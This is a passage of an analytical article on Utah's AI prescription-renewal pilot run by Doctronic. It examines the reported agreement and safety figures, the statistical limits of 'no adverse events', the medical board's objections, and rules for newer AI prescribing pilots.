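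Counting renewals separately for each drug group is much safer. With a single total, the system could qualify to renew blood thinners after 250 renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs, even if no doctor had ever seen it handle a blood thinner.

The pilot was still in Phase One in August 2026, the latest date for which its phase has been reported, so doctors were approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its page for patients already says that a doctor does not need to approve each renewal, but this is true only of the later phases.

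The agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November 2026, after the first 12 months had ended, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### The results so far

On 22 October 2026 KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

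The AI therefore completed at most about a quarter of requests. By contrast, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. The two sets of figures probably count different things, since many people may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list before the AI made any recommendation. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of cases, 600 renewals would imply about 830 recommendations or handovers, and nearly 1,500 requests that ended earlier. Some of those patients may have gone without their medicine, so what happened to them matters for judging the service.

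The 97% figure counts cases in which at least one of two doctors agreed with the AI, according to Fierce Healthcare. In the five-month data, the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually considered the extra information unnecessary.

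A second opinion used this way can raise the score but not lower it, because the second doctor reviews only the cases where the first one hesitated. If both doctors had to agree, the score could not be higher than 91%. The other 9% of cases are the most relevant to contraindications, because in them a doctor thought that a relevant fact might be missing. Even if a colleague thought the fact wasn't needed, we still don't know what the blood test would have shown.

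According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fair point in its favour. The system also seems cautious, since doctors judged 31% of its handovers unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state says it is in no hurry for that, which seems wise while nobody knows how many of the "unnecessary" handovers involved an unseen problem.

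The October figures also include 13 renewals (a little over 2% of 600) with safety concerns where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. In Phase One, a doctor can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the drug. In Phase Two, the doctor would find the problem only after the prescription had gone out. In Phase Three, doctors would sample 5% to 10% of renewals and could expect to see only about one of the 13.

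### Why agreement can't reveal a missing fact

Suppose the AI approves 1,000 renewals, and 20 of the patients have kidney disease that makes their drug unsafe. The disease doesn't appear in the patients' answers or the pharmacy records. A doctor who reviews the same information also approves all 1,000. The AI and the doctor agree 100% of the time, but all 20 patients get an unsafe drug.

Agreement would be 100% whether 0, 20 or 200 of the 1,000 patients had hidden kidney disease, because the doctor would see the same information in each case. The score can show that the AI uses the available facts as a doctor would, but not whether those facts are enough. The NHS study had the same limitation.

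More careful reviewers can fix this only if they also get more information. The state has started an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. For a random sample of approved renewals, those clinicians could obtain the patient's full record, call the patient and order any overdue blood test. They could then count the contraindications that the AI couldn't have detected from the information it had.

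The state's plan to encourage record sharing would allow a cheaper version of this test. When a patient agrees to share a record, Doctronic could run its check with and without it. The share of decisions that change would roughly measure what is missing from the pharmacy data. It would probably underestimate this for patients who have no regular doctor, because their records contain less.

### What "no adverse events" can establish

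If none of 600 renewals harmed anyone, the true rate of harm could still be well above zero. Let *p* be the chance that a renewal causes harm. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none is usually taken to be the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 600 renewals, *p* could be as high as 3/600, or one harmed patient in every 200 renewals. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without any harm.

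The 0.5% upper limit is also optimistic because it holds only if somebody notices every case of harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes that it "becomes aware" of. A patient whose kidneys get worse over several months would probably see their own doctor, who might not connect the problem with the renewal or know to tell the company. If Doctronic learned of only half the cases of harm, the limit would double to 1%.

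Repeat customers weaken the evidence further. Matt Pavelle, the company's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return for second and third prescriptions, so 600 renewals may come from far fewer than 600 patients. Doctors also reviewed the renewals before patients received them, so a clean record reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors.

A lack of reported harm is even weaker evidence that the system catches contraindications, since most patients who take a contraindicated drug for a few months will not have a serious reaction. If 12 of the 600 renewals were for patients with a hidden contraindication, and each had a 10% chance of causing noticeable harm, the chance of seeing no such harm would be 0.9¹², or about 28%.

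About three months after the launch, the state made a more modest claim. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension (Perrone's news story dates the letter to March). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, including a check for contraindications and new interactions. Without one, the board says, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the pilot began.

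The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a licensed doctor reviews every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of Phase One, although the doctor is missing the same facts as the AI. It does not justify Phase Three, when most renewals would have no such review. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the department told the station the board's concerns were "rooted in misperceptions". The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

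The best argument for the pilot is that many patients don't get the careful assessment the board describes. The state notes in its memo that a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. In Utah, a pharmacist can already give a patient an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The state concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know them. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant for.

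Deseret News (2026) reports that some patients who need a renewal put off seeing a doctor and go without their medicine, which is dangerous for people with high blood pressure or diabetes. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. The company charged $4 per renewal at launch and by July listed the service as free, while a video visit with one of its doctors costs $39.

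The memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. An AI renewal service could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop because of side effects, price or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, but that includes being unable to afford it. The state's page on the pilot reported no robust evidence of benefit after three months, because most of the relevant measurements come in later phases.

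Whether the service makes a patient safer depends on what they would have done without it. An imperfect check is probably better for a patient who has no doctor and would otherwise stop taking blood pressure tablets, but it probably leaves a patient worse off if their own doctor would have ordered a kidney test. Results that combine the two groups could hide harm to the second, so the state should ask patients how they would otherwise have got their medicine and report the groups separately.

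Replacing visits could also make later checks worse, because a visit is when a doctor measures blood pressure, orders tests and hears about new illnesses. Fewer visits would leave less in the record for the next check. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew each drug without seeing a clinician, which should contain this problem if the limits are strict enough. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that patients also lose a chance of preventive care, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

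Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Mello considers most of the drugs on the list low-risk but worries that AI's role will expand quickly once a state has approved it. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, including some diabetes injections.

### Rules for newer pilots

Utah has since approved an AI system that writes first prescriptions for acne. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Mesko (2026) adds in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* that the system, from Nolla Health, can choose only from a fixed list of treatments applied to the skin. This rules out isotretinoin capsules, so the system can't prescribe them to someone whose pregnancy it has missed. Restricting the drugs works even when a patient's record is wrong. Nolla and August AI, which is testing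 another renewal service in Utah, must also refer uncertain cases to doctors.

The federal government does not appear to require these checks. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its own rules for the Doctronic pilot, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. For now, the rules on what the system must ask, which records it must check and when it must call a doctor come mainly from Doctronic's agreement with Utah, which the state can change or end at any time.
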